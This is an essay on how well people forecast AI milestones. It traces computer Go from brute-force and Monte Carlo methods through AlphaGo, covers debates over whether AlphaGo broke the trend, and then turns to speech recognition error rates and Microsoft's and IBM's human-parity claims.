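In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures an opposing group of stones, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. A typical game lasts about 200 moves and offers at least 200 choices per turn, according to *Cracking Go* (2007), an IEEE Spectrum article by Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. Chess offers about 38 choices per turn.

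Even with alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work of a search by about 14 in Go, compared with six in chess. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search 12 plies of chess in about 15 seconds. The same search in Go would have taken it nearly four days.

Scoring the final positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program can mostly count pieces, but a Go program must first determine which stones the opponent can capture. Hsu estimated that doing this for one group of stones could require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A game often has more than ten groups, and whether one can be captured may depend on its neighbours.

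Shortly before the 1997 rematch between Deep Blue and Kasparov, DeCoste wrote in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* that Go's complexity "seems certain to protect it" from brute force. He also had considerable doubts that brute force would beat Kasparov. His chess forecast proved wrong within months, but his Go forecast held up. He did not predict when a program using another method might succeed at Go.

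### A hundred years, or a $1,000 bet

In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go player, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the game. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of the programs' weakness, but it didn't include a rate of improvement from which to calculate a date.

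The same year, the programmer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a computer scientist, thought the answers were too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted.

computer-go.info, a website run by Nick Wedd, gives the details of the match, which took place in London in the last days of December 2010. Tromp had been a Dutch 1 kyu when he made the bet and was by then a strong European 2 dan, so the threshold had risen by about two grades. Zen, probably the strongest program available, did not take part because its author had declined. Cook used Many Faces of Go instead, and Tromp won 4–0.

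Tromp played Zen in January 2012 and lost 3–1. His forecast was therefore right by a margin of about a year, or possibly less, since nobody knows how Zen would have done in London.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs made little use of faster processors between about 2000 and 2006. This changed when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in September 2006, while a French team was developing a closely related algorithm.

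The new method, Monte Carlo tree search, avoids scoring unfinished positions. The program instead plays the game to the end with largely random moves, because the winner of a finished game is easy to determine. One such game is almost no evidence of how good a move is, but if one move leads to a win in 6,000 of 10,000 random games and another in only 4,000, the first is probably better.

The program also has to decide which moves deserve more random games. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, UCT, gives each move a score and tries the one with the highest:

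score = w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of games the program has tried with that move, w is the number of those it won, and N is the total number of games from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 60 games out of 100 and move B has won 5 out of 10. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its score soon falls below A's.

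The program uses the same rule to choose the opponent's replies and its own answers. It then adds a new position to the tree, plays a random game from there and updates the counts for every move on the path. As a result, it searches promising lines deeply and spends little time on poor ones. Random games can run in parallel, so the program benefits from more processors as well as from faster ones.

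Go programs first achieved strong results on small boards. In August 2009, Fuego won one of two games against Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional, on a 9×9 board. Fuego's developers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014) that the program had played at grandmaster level while knowing only the basic rules.

### Hsu's case for brute force

Hsu thought chess methods would work for Go after all. In his 2007 article, he predicted that a machine would play Go at world champion strength within ten years, and he was organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia to test the underlying ideas.

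Hsu's first step was to shrink the search with null-move pruning. The program simulates a pass, which gives the opponent two moves in a row, and if its position still looks good after a shallower search, it stops examining that line. He estimated that this reduces the multiplier per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, or less than four in Go. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then search 12 plies.

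Scoring a position still took a lot of computation. Most fights in Go occupy a small part of the board, so Hsu proposed storing the result of each fight and reusing it wherever nothing nearby had changed. He thought this might reduce the work of scoring a position to the equivalent of searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions. At the upper figure, the machine would have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

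He thought hardware could provide that factor. A single modern chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, a machine with 480 such chips would be at least another 100 times faster, and ten more years of progress in chips would provide the last factor of 100. Finally, he assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. If they calculated deeper, the same machine might not be enough.

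Hsu noted that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, and he compared them to the chess experts of the 1960s. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post replying to him, called Monte Carlo search the most promising direction and described his plan as the old Deep Blue design with more computing power. Hsu's critics had the better evidence, because Monte Carlo programs were already improving and his method for scoring positions was untested.

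### The programs' ranks, 1991 to 2015

Most of the evidence on the programs' strength comes from handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. In *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, Wedd converts the results into ranks. He counts one handicap stone as one amateur grade and each professional grade as a third of a stone, so a professional 1 dan equals an amateur 6⅓ dan and a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan. He counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ amateur grades. For example, when Zen beat a professional 6 dan (equal to an amateur 8 dan) with five stones in 2011, it played like an amateur of 8 − 4½ = 3½ dan.

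The table applies these rules to games listed on computer-go.info. For each year from 2008, it gives the best result against a professional in which programs won at least half the games. It leaves out AlphaGo, which beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015.

| Year | Program and score | Opponent | Handicap stones | Implied amateur rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath, 3–0 | young amateur 5 dans | 17 | 12½ kyu |
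| 1995 | HandTalk, 2–1 | trainee professionals | 13 | 7½ kyu |
| 1997 | HandTalk, 2–1 | trainee professionals | 11 | 5½ kyu |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone, 1–0 | professional 4 dan | 7 | 1 dan |
| 2009 | MoGo, 1–1 | professional 1 dan | 6 | 1 dan |
| 2010 | Zen, 1–0 | professional 4 dan | 6 | 2 dan |
| 2011 | Zen, 1–0 | professional 6 dan | 5 | 3½ dan |
| 2012 | Zen, 1–0 | professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
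| 2013 | Crazy Stone and Zen, 1–1 in total | professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone, 1–0 | professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |
| 2015 | DolBaram, 1–0 | professional 9 dan | 4 | 5½ dan |

A second series comes from the KGS Go Server, where programs played ordinary users online. Leitl (2012), in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, reproduces a post by the programmer Chris Ball that lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012. These ranks agree with the handicap games to within about one grade. But according to computer-go.info, Zen reached 3 dan on KGS in 2009, a year earlier than in Ball's list, which would make its later rise slower.

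The 1990s figures are very unreliable. HandTalk looked like a 5½ kyu player in November 1997, but in July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur, beat it after giving it a 17-stone handicap. That implies a rank below 21 kyu. Gailly had played many games against the program and learned its weaknesses, while the trainees hardly knew it. In August 1998 another strong amateur, Martin Müller, beat Many Faces of Go after giving it 29 stones. Elsewhere on his site, Wedd puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu. Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit because their play was partly random.

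Wedd lists other weaknesses that affect the later years too. He treats ranks from different countries and servers as equal, though they differ considerably, and the programs that played in public may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of their day. The hardware also varied. When MoGo first beat a professional with nine stones, in August 2008, it ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, while Zen used 22 cores for its four-stone win in 2012. The programs themselves had therefore improved more than their ranks indicate, and a forecaster could have expected a further gain if someone ran one of the new programs on a very large machine.

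### What the ranks implied in 2011 and 2014

A straight line through these ranks gives a date for each of two thresholds. The first is professional 2 dan, or amateur 6⅔ dan on Wedd's scale, which was Fan Hui's rank when AlphaGo beat him in October 2015. The second is professional 9 dan, which stands in for the level of the top-ranked player AlphaGo beat in May 2017.

| Data used | Grades gained per year | Level with a professional 2 dan | Level with a professional 9 dan |
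|---|---|---|---|
| KGS, 2009 to 2011 | 1.5 | 2013 | 2014 |
| Handicap games, 2008 to 2011 | 0.9 | 2015 | 2017 |
| Handicap games, 1997 to 2011 | 0.6 | 2017 | 2021 |
| Handicap games, 2008 to 2012 | 1.2 | 2013 | 2015 |
| Handicap games, 2008 to 2014 | 0.8 | 2015 or 2016 | 2018 or 2019 |
| Handicap games, 1997 to 2014 | 0.6 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Handicap games, 2012 to 2014 | none | never | never |

The handicap games from 2008 to 2011 give both years exactly, but this is mostly luck, because the 2011 rank rests on very few games and Wedd treats a win as evidence of strength only to within about a stone. If Zen was one grade weaker that year, the line reaches 9 dan in 2023, and if it was one grade stronger, in 2015. Forecasters did have a good reason to start in 2008 and ignore the older ranks, because they knew at the time that the programs had changed to a method that could use more computing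 power.

Programs then stopped improving by this measure. A trend line fitted to data up to 2012 gave a date of 2015 for champion level, and two more years without progress moved that date to 2018 or 2019. It moved by more than two years because the flat years also reduced the line's slope. By September 2015 the updated line gave 2020. A forecaster who updated the line every year would have moved further from the right date as that date approached.

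Part of the slowdown may be due to organisers repeatedly choosing four-stone handicaps for matches against 9 dans, since a program that had improved by half a grade would still have won at four stones. computer-go.info lists no three-stone game against a professional between 2012 and 2014. In March 2015 Crazy Stone lost one to Cho Chikun, a 9 dan, and Zen later lost one to a 2 dan. Games without a handicap against the German amateur 6 dan Franz-Josef Dickhut also suggest that little had changed. Crazy Stone lost to him 3–1 in 2014, and Zen lost by the same score in 2015.

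### Forecasts after Zen's rise

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extrapolated the trend and got a date of about 2015 for superhuman play. This is between 2014 and 2017, the dates we get by extrapolating the two recent series from 2011.

Players who watched the programs improve on KGS were more cautious. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a forum thread from about two years after Zen reached 1 dan, one player called the progress stunning and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. When Althofer asked players about the recent advances in another thread, *Provocative Question*, one guessed that it would take at least about five years, and another could not see how Monte Carlo search could ever match top professionals. Before Tromp's match, a 4 dan on KGS had insisted in *The Shodan Go Bet* that he could not lose to a computer in his lifetime, but by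 early 2012 Zen outranked him there.

The two best-known forecasts that machines would need another decade date from 2014. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone had just beaten Norimoto Yoda, a 9 dan, with a four-stone handicap when a reporter for *Wired* asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. By Wedd's conversion, closing that gap in ten years requires an improvement of about a third of a grade a year, less than half the average rate since 2008. Coulom's estimate was a reasonable compromise between the earlier rate of improvement and two years of no visible progress.

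In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast on a rate of improvement. He put Zen at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012, with programs gaining about one dan a year, and concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. A decade is right if every grade takes a year, because there are ten steps from amateur 6 dan through 7 dan to professional 9 dan. But professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones. The gap between amateur 6 dan and professional 9 dan was only three amateur grades on Wedd's scale and 3.4 grades (340 points) on the European one, so at Bostrom's rate programs would have closed it in 2015 or 2016. If he did count grades this way, most of his error came from the scale, and his estimate of the trend was close to the one from the handicap games.

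The December 2014 blog post *The New Chess World Champion* uses László Mérő's measure of the range of human skill in a game, which counts the steps from a beginner to the champion when the better player at each step scores 75%. Chess has 11 steps, the Japanese chess game shogi 14 and Go 25. Computers were then close to the top of shogi, so at nine years per step, the 11 further steps to the top of Go would take 99 years, almost exactly Hut's figure. The post rejects this calculation because better algorithms had brought sudden gains in chess and could do so in Go.

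Such a gain was already under way. A reader's comment under the post describes a new neural network from researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, which had learned to predict the moves of human professionals. Without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against the older program GNU Go and 12% against Fuego, which played 100,000 random games per move. The rank series did not reflect this work, so a forecaster had to read the research to know about it.

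At an AI conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, predicted that computers would play Go at a superhuman level within five years at most. Around the same time, according to the game-AI specialist Alex Champandard, experts at a meeting generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Both accounts appeared only after AlphaGo's first win, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts published before it.

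| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Date for champion level | Error against 2017, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | weakness of existing programs | about 2097 or later | +80 or more |
| 2007 | Hsu | brute force and faster chips | by 2017 | 0 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | trend in playing strength | about 2015 | −2 |
| 2014 | Coulom | judgement | about 2024 | +7 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | one dan a year | about 2024 | +7 |
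| 2015 | Bowling | judgement | by 2020 | +3 |

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) states that experts had predicted a computer would need at least ten more years to beat an elite professional. Coulom's and Bostrom's estimates are close to that, but Yamashita's and Bowling's are not. There seems to have been no systematic survey of Go programmers in those years, so "experts" probably means the few whom journalists had quoted.

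Hsu's date was the most accurate, but his reasoning was largely wrong. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player nine years and seven months after his article appeared, but it combined Monte Carlo search with neural networks that evaluated positions and suggested moves. Nobody built the machine he described, which would have stored the results of fights and searched 100 trillion positions a second. He correctly expected much more computing power to help, but he thought it would be used for exhaustive search. Yamashita's date was also partly lucky, because the trend he extended stalled after 2012 and a different kind of program made up the shortfall.

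## AlphaGo's win and whether it broke the trend, 2015 to 2017

In September 2015, the trend in Go programs' ranks suggested that a program would beat a lower-ranked professional at about that time and the champion in about 2020. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, had been working on the game since about 2014 but had not announced how strong its program was.

### The matches

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, behind closed doors at DeepMind's office. It won all five formal games. In five informal games with less thinking time, Fan won two. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the program had been "stronger than perhaps we were expecting", according to Le Roux (2016), in *Game over?*

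In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in Seoul. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo led the fourth game until Lee's 78th move, to which its networks had given little weight, and never recovered.

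Around New Year 2017 an improved version of AlphaGo played professionals online under the name Master and won all 60 games, nearly all played very fast. In May that version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0, though it won the first game by only half a point. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. In October it announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned entirely from games against itself.

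| Version | Date | Chips used to play | Elo rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 Google AI chips | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4 Google AI chips | 4858 | 3–0 against Ke Jie |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 Google AI chips | 5185 | 89–11 against Master |

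*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts Crazy Stone, one of the two best earlier programs, at about 1900 on the same scale. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which means those players rate a little below 3700. On these figures, the version that beat Fan Hui was about 500 points weaker than the best humans, and the version that beat Lee was roughly level with them or slightly stronger. The higher ratings are less certain because they rest mostly on games between AlphaGo versions, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

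### How the networks joined the search

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier programs and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves by strong human players, until it predicted their choice 57% of the time. Google puts the previous record at 44%. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it towards the moves that won.

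The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which earlier Go programs could not do reliably. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game so that it couldn't memorise games. The policy network played each game to the end to determine the winner. According to Kierulf (2016) in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, the value network is slightly less accurate than playing out a position with the best networks, but needs 15,000 times less computation.

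During a search, AlphaGo picks the next move to examine with a rule that resembles UCT:

score = w/n + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move. As in UCT, w/n is the move's average result, n is the number of times it has been tried, and N is the total number of tries from that position. In basic UCT, an untried move has an infinite score, so the program must try all 200 or so moves once before it repeats any. AlphaGo's rule removes that requirement. With c = 1 and 100 tries so far, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 scores 3.0, while one with a probability of 0.001 scores 0.01 and may never be tried. This saves a lot of computation, but the program can miss a good move that the policy network rates as improbable.

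When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. The policy network needs 3 milliseconds per move, so a 200-move game would take 0.6 seconds. DeepMind therefore used a simpler, less precise move-picker for these games that was 1,000 times faster. Kierulf reports that combining the estimate with the game result worked better than using either alone.

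According to Google, AlphaGo's policy network could beat the best existing Go programs even before DeepMind added search. It played the move it ranked highest without looking ahead, while those programs built enormous search trees.

### Who expected another decade

Google said in its announcement that AlphaGo's success came ten years early. Hassabis repeated the claim in 2026, writing that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible".

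Several experts confirmed that they were surprised. Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, collected reactions the day after the announcement. Francesca Rossi of IBM said researchers had not expected the result so soon, and the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, had thought it was at least five years away and more likely ten. Two weeks before the announcement, and three months after Fan Hui had lost to AlphaGo, Kierulf had encouraged podcast listeners to learn Go before computers conquered it.

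These recollections are fairly credible, because people have little reason to invent a forecast that makes them look wrong. They also agree with the estimates of about ten years that Rémi Coulom and Nick Bostrom had published in 2014. However, Hiroshi Yamashita and Michael Bowling had given earlier dates, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, later wrote that he and others had disputed Coulom's estimate on Twitter before the win. It is therefore fair to say "many experts", but "experts" alone would imply more agreement than there was.

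DeepMind's claim was also premature in January 2016. The forecasts that it would take another decade were about beating top professionals, and Fan Hui was ranked only 2 dan. Stuart Russell told Conn that the world champion was considerably stronger, and that it was too early to say whether the result was as big as Kasparov's defeat. The win over Fan Hui was in line with the trend in handicap games since 2008. The claim became reasonable only when Lee lost in March.

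### Yudkowsky's claim and Brundage's reply

On the day of the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He credited the observation to DeepMind's researchers, but they had reported what experts expected, not what the trend implied. Yudkowsky cared more about the method than about Go. People play Go largely by intuition, and because a neural network could suddenly do the same, he thought such networks might soon learn many other human skills. He also took the result as evidence that performance does not always follow a smooth curve.

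Brundage argued a few weeks later, before the match against Lee, that the win was impressive but less sudden than the press suggested. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more computing power than any earlier Go program he knew of. Other Go programs had also been improving quickly. Brundage thought that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend but that forecasters should have allowed for a large new effort.

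His evidence about the other programs is strong. Facebook's darkforest, which also combined a neural network with tree search, had gained two or three grades within months and reached 5 dan on the KGS Go Server. An experimental version of Zen reached 7 dan there in January 2016, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Zen had been at 1 dan in 2009, so it had gained an average of nearly 0.9 grades a year and made up for the years when it seemed to stall, without DeepMind's help. At that rate it would have reached the level of a professional 9 dan in about 2018. But Zen held 7 dan only briefly, and it reached that rank three months after Fan Hui's defeat, so nobody could have used it to predict that match.

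The argument about hardware is weaker. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different machines, allowing two seconds a move.

| Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

AlphaGo kept about four fifths of its rating lead over Crazy Stone when it ran on one computer. The best single-machine version was rated about 990 points above Crazy Stone. The version with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors had more than 20 times as much hardware, but its rating was only 250 points higher. It won 77% of games between the two, which corresponds to a gap of 210 points. Against other programs, the single-machine version lost only one of 500 games, and it beat them even after giving them four free moves.

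Brundage had a point about the bottom of the hardware range. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about 280 points above Crazy Stone, and more hardware alone raised it to a professional's level. But more than half of that gain came from adding a second graphics processor, which any university laboratory could have afforded. So a lack of hardware for playing games can't explain why nobody else had built such a program, although training the networks was far more expensive.

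Hardware explains even less of AlphaGo's later gains. According to Silver and Hassabis, the machine that beat Fan Hui had a rated power of more than 40,000 watts, and the one that beat Lee about 10,000. Master ran on a single machine with four chips, yet its playing strength was rated 1,700 points higher than that of the version that beat Fan Hui.

### The jump in years

The size of the jump depends on which version of AlphaGo is counted, how strong earlier programs were and how fast they had been improving. The table starts from Crazy Stone and uses three rates of earlier progress. Two are estimated from handicap games: 0.6 grades a year from 1997 to 2014, and 0.8 from 2008 to 2014. The third is Bostrom's assumption of one grade a year. One grade, or handicap stone, is worth about 230 Elo points on DeepMind's chart.

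| How AlphaGo's lead is measured | Lead in grades | Years at 0.6 a year | Years at 0.8 a year | Years at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, single machine, 2015 | 4.3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Ratings, 176 graphics processors, 2015 | 5.4 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ratings, AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 8.0 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Ratings, AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | 12.9 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| Games against Fan Hui, 2015 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
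| Games against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4.5 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The estimates in the last two rows don't rely on games between programs. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, counting the informal ones, which is the score expected of a player about 240 points, or roughly one stone, stronger. Fan's professional rank equals amateur 6⅔ dan on Nick Wedd's scale, so AlphaGo played at about 7.7 dan, compared with Crazy Stone's 5½ in 2014. The same calculation for the 4–1 win over Lee, a professional 9 dan, gives about amateur 10 dan.

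For the version that beat Fan Hui, the ratings give a lead of 5.4 grades, while the games against people give only 2.2. Luck accounts for part of the difference, because ten games are so few that AlphaGo could have been anywhere from slightly weaker than Fan to nearly three stones stronger. Even three stones would make the lead only about four grades. Crazy Stone's best handicap results might also have overstated its strength, but its 3–1 loss to a German amateur 6 dan without a handicap also implies a rank of about 5 dan. The likeliest explanation for the rest is that games between programs exaggerated AlphaGo's lead. The comparison with people is the better guide for dating when programs reached human level.

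Whether a decade was a sensible forecast also depends on the scale. On DeepMind's scale, the best people were almost 1,800 points above Crazy Stone, and programs improving at 0.8 grades a year would have needed nearly ten years to close the gap. On Wedd's scale, a professional 9 dan was only 3½ grades above Crazy Stone, or a little over four years away at the same rate. A forecaster who extended the same trend could therefore have supported either Coulom's date or one five years earlier.

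One reason for the disagreement is that a handicap stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players. DeepMind said in 2017 that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The first pair's ratings differ by 595 points and the second pair's by 1,119, so a stone was worth about 200 points between the first two programs and about 370 between the second two. A program that gains one stone every year will therefore seem to speed up on a plot of its Elo rating.

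### Christiano's argument about investment

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the subject with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. Christiano thought AlphaGo's wins over people were only slightly ahead of schedule. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, he said, and had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan by 2012. Nearly four years later, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger, and extra hardware accounted for about one of those stones. The best human players were then only one or two stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan.

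Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure afterwards because they made the curve look smooth. He asked whether professional ranks were also close together in Elo points, and he thought going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the charge of hindsight, but DeepMind's figures support Yudkowsky's suspicion about the measure, because progress near the top looks smaller in stones than in Elo points.

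Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer on what happened after Go programs passed human level. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind's best system of 2017 was five or six years ahead of the trend. He then calculated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At an earlier rate of 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something more for inflated ratings, but his final best guess was still about ten years. Yudkowsky had given about the same figure for AlphaGo's first announcement.

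Christiano still denied that this was evidence for sudden jumps in AI generally, because few people had worked on Go. He argued that in a neglected field, one well-funded team can overtake everyone by making improvements that others never had the money to try. Where companies already spend heavily, someone will usually have made the easy improvements, so large jumps are rare. The chess record fits this argument quite well, since IBM's spending on Deep Blue continued a long run of expensive machines. Nobody had run a comparable Go project before DeepMind.

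His argument is more useful for explaining the jump than it would have been for predicting it. A forecaster who accepted it in 2015 would have had to guess whether a large company was about to invest in Go, and could not have learned that from the programs' ranks.

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether strength also jumped inside DeepMind, or whether the team had tried many designs that got steadily better. The ratings of the released versions show this only for the period after October 2015. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the next five months and 1,119 in the 14 months after that. Even the slower rate is almost five times the 200 points a year that Christiano used for earlier programs, but the gains suggest rapid improvement over many months more than a single leap.

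### What a forecaster could have known in September 2015

The public record in September 2015 was enough to forecast Fan Hui's defeat well, but not a champion's. The trend line put champion level at 2020, four years after Lee's defeat and three years after Ke Jie's.

Forecasters also had reasons to expect the champion to lose earlier than the trend line implied. A neural network had already learned to choose good moves without looking ahead, and game-AI experts thought that a company like Google could speed up progress. A forecaster who knew this could have justified a range of 2016 to 2021, with the early years allowing for the chance that such an effort already existed. That range would have included both champions' defeats, but it is very wide for an event only six months away.

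Even after DeepMind's announcement, outsiders had only old data. The published rating of about 3140 was some 500 points below the best human players, and the Elo formula gives a player that far behind an expected score of 5%. Lee said he was confident of winning. Russell did not think human supremacy would necessarily last much longer, but he made no firm prediction. By the time Lee played in Seoul, the rating was five months old and AlphaGo had gained almost 600 points, a gain only DeepMind could measure.

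## Speech recognition error rates and claims of human parity, 1997 to 2017

Speech researchers had a published human score almost two decades before software reached it, unlike the people who followed ImageNet before 2014. They also had years of error rates on similar recordings. Yet their forecasts of human parity moved later as software approached it. When software reached the published score, Microsoft and IBM disagreed about whether this was human parity, although their systems were almost equally accurate.

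The main test uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. CallHome, a harder collection, contains calls between friends and relatives. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST built a test from both, with 40 sides of conversations and about 21,500 words from each. Microsoft and IBM used the same recordings 16 years later.

### Error rates from 1994 to 2017

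Lippmann (1997) collected the early results in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*. In 1994 a program that was among the best at transcribing newspaper sentences read aloud had a word error rate of about 67% on Switchboard. By 1996 more training recordings and better methods had brought the error rate down to 43%. A large part of the difficulty was that the speech was conversational. In one experiment, people held a conversation and later read its transcript aloud, and the software's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading.

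For the next few years the best figures come from NIST's evaluations. The speech research group ISIP reports the 1997 results, and NIST (2000) reports those from March 2000. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) gives IBM's later results, and Xiong and colleagues give Microsoft's.

| Date | Switchboard | CallHome | Both together |
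|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 67% | | |
| 1996 | 43% | | |
| Autumn 1997, best results | 35.1% | 53.7% | 44.9% |
| March 2000, best system | | | 25.4% |
| About 2013 | 14% | | |
| 2015, IBM | 8.0% | | |
| 2016, IBM | 6.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| 2016, Microsoft (revised February 2017) | 5.8% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| March 2017, IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 7.9% |

The combined figures for 2016 and 2017 are averages weighted by word count. The date of the 14% result is approximate, because Saon and colleagues say only that error rates were at that level "just a few years ago".

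Much of the fall in error from 44.9% to 25.4% between 1997 and 2000 came from easier recordings. *New Features in the CU-HTK System* gives Cambridge University's error on NIST's September 1998 test as 39.5%. Hain, Woodland and colleagues (2000) report that the Cambridge team's changes over the next 18 months reduced the system's error on that same test by 11%, which would bring it to about 35%. The improved system then scored 25.4% on the 2000 test. So less than a third of Cambridge's 14-point drop between the two tests came from improvements to the system.

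NIST's results allow a second check, because the company Dragon entered its 1998 system again in 2000. That system had an error rate of 30.0% on the new recordings, so the best system of 2000 made only 15% fewer errors than an 18-month-old one.

Progress then slowed. The best system in NIST's 2002 evaluation had an error rate of 23.9%, again on new recordings. According to the blogger srconstantin, the error rate for conversational speech recognition levelled off well above 10% before neural networks produced a sudden improvement in 2011.

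Speech recognisers of the time had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated which speech sounds best fitted each short slice of audio, and a language model estimated how likely each word was to follow the words before it. The program then looked for the sentence that scored best on both. Microsoft researchers showed that a deep neural network made a much better acoustic model than the usual statistical method. Other teams adopted such networks, and later replaced much of the language model with them too.

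On the 2000 test, the combined error fell from 25.4% to 8.4% in less than 17 years, an average relative decline of just over 6% a year. But progress was slow for a long period and very fast for a few years, which made it hard to date the crossing to human level.

### What the error rates implied in 2000, 2010 and 2013

The table extrapolates the error rates to three human scores, assuming that they fall by a constant percentage each year. Microsoft's transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 8.6% on the two collections together. IBM's best transcriber had 5.1% and 6.0%. Neither company's figures existed before 2016, so a forecaster before then would have used the third score, Lippmann's 4%. The first, second and fourth rows use combined results, and the others use Switchboard alone.

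| Cut-off and data | Yearly fall | Microsoft's transcribers | IBM's best transcriber | Lippmann's 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, NIST's best results since 1997 | 21% | 2005 | 2006 | 2008 |
| 2000, Cambridge on one test since 1998 | 7.5% | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
| 2010, Switchboard since 1997 | at most 7% | 2022 or later | 2024 or later | 2028 or later |
| 2010, NIST's best results of 2000 and 2002 | 3% | 2037 | 2050 | 2064 |
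| 2013, Switchboard since 1997 | 6% | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2013, assuming a fall of a quarter a year | 25% | 2016 | 2016 or 2017 | 2017 |

Microsoft announced human parity in October 2016. In 2000, a forecaster who took NIST's published results at face value would have predicted it 11 years too early. A forecaster who noticed that the test had changed, and instead used Cambridge's rate of improvement on a single set of recordings, would have been only about two years too early. The second method was better, but it also needed luck, because it projected 18 months of one team's work far into the future and came close only because slow and fast years happened to average out to nearly the same rate.

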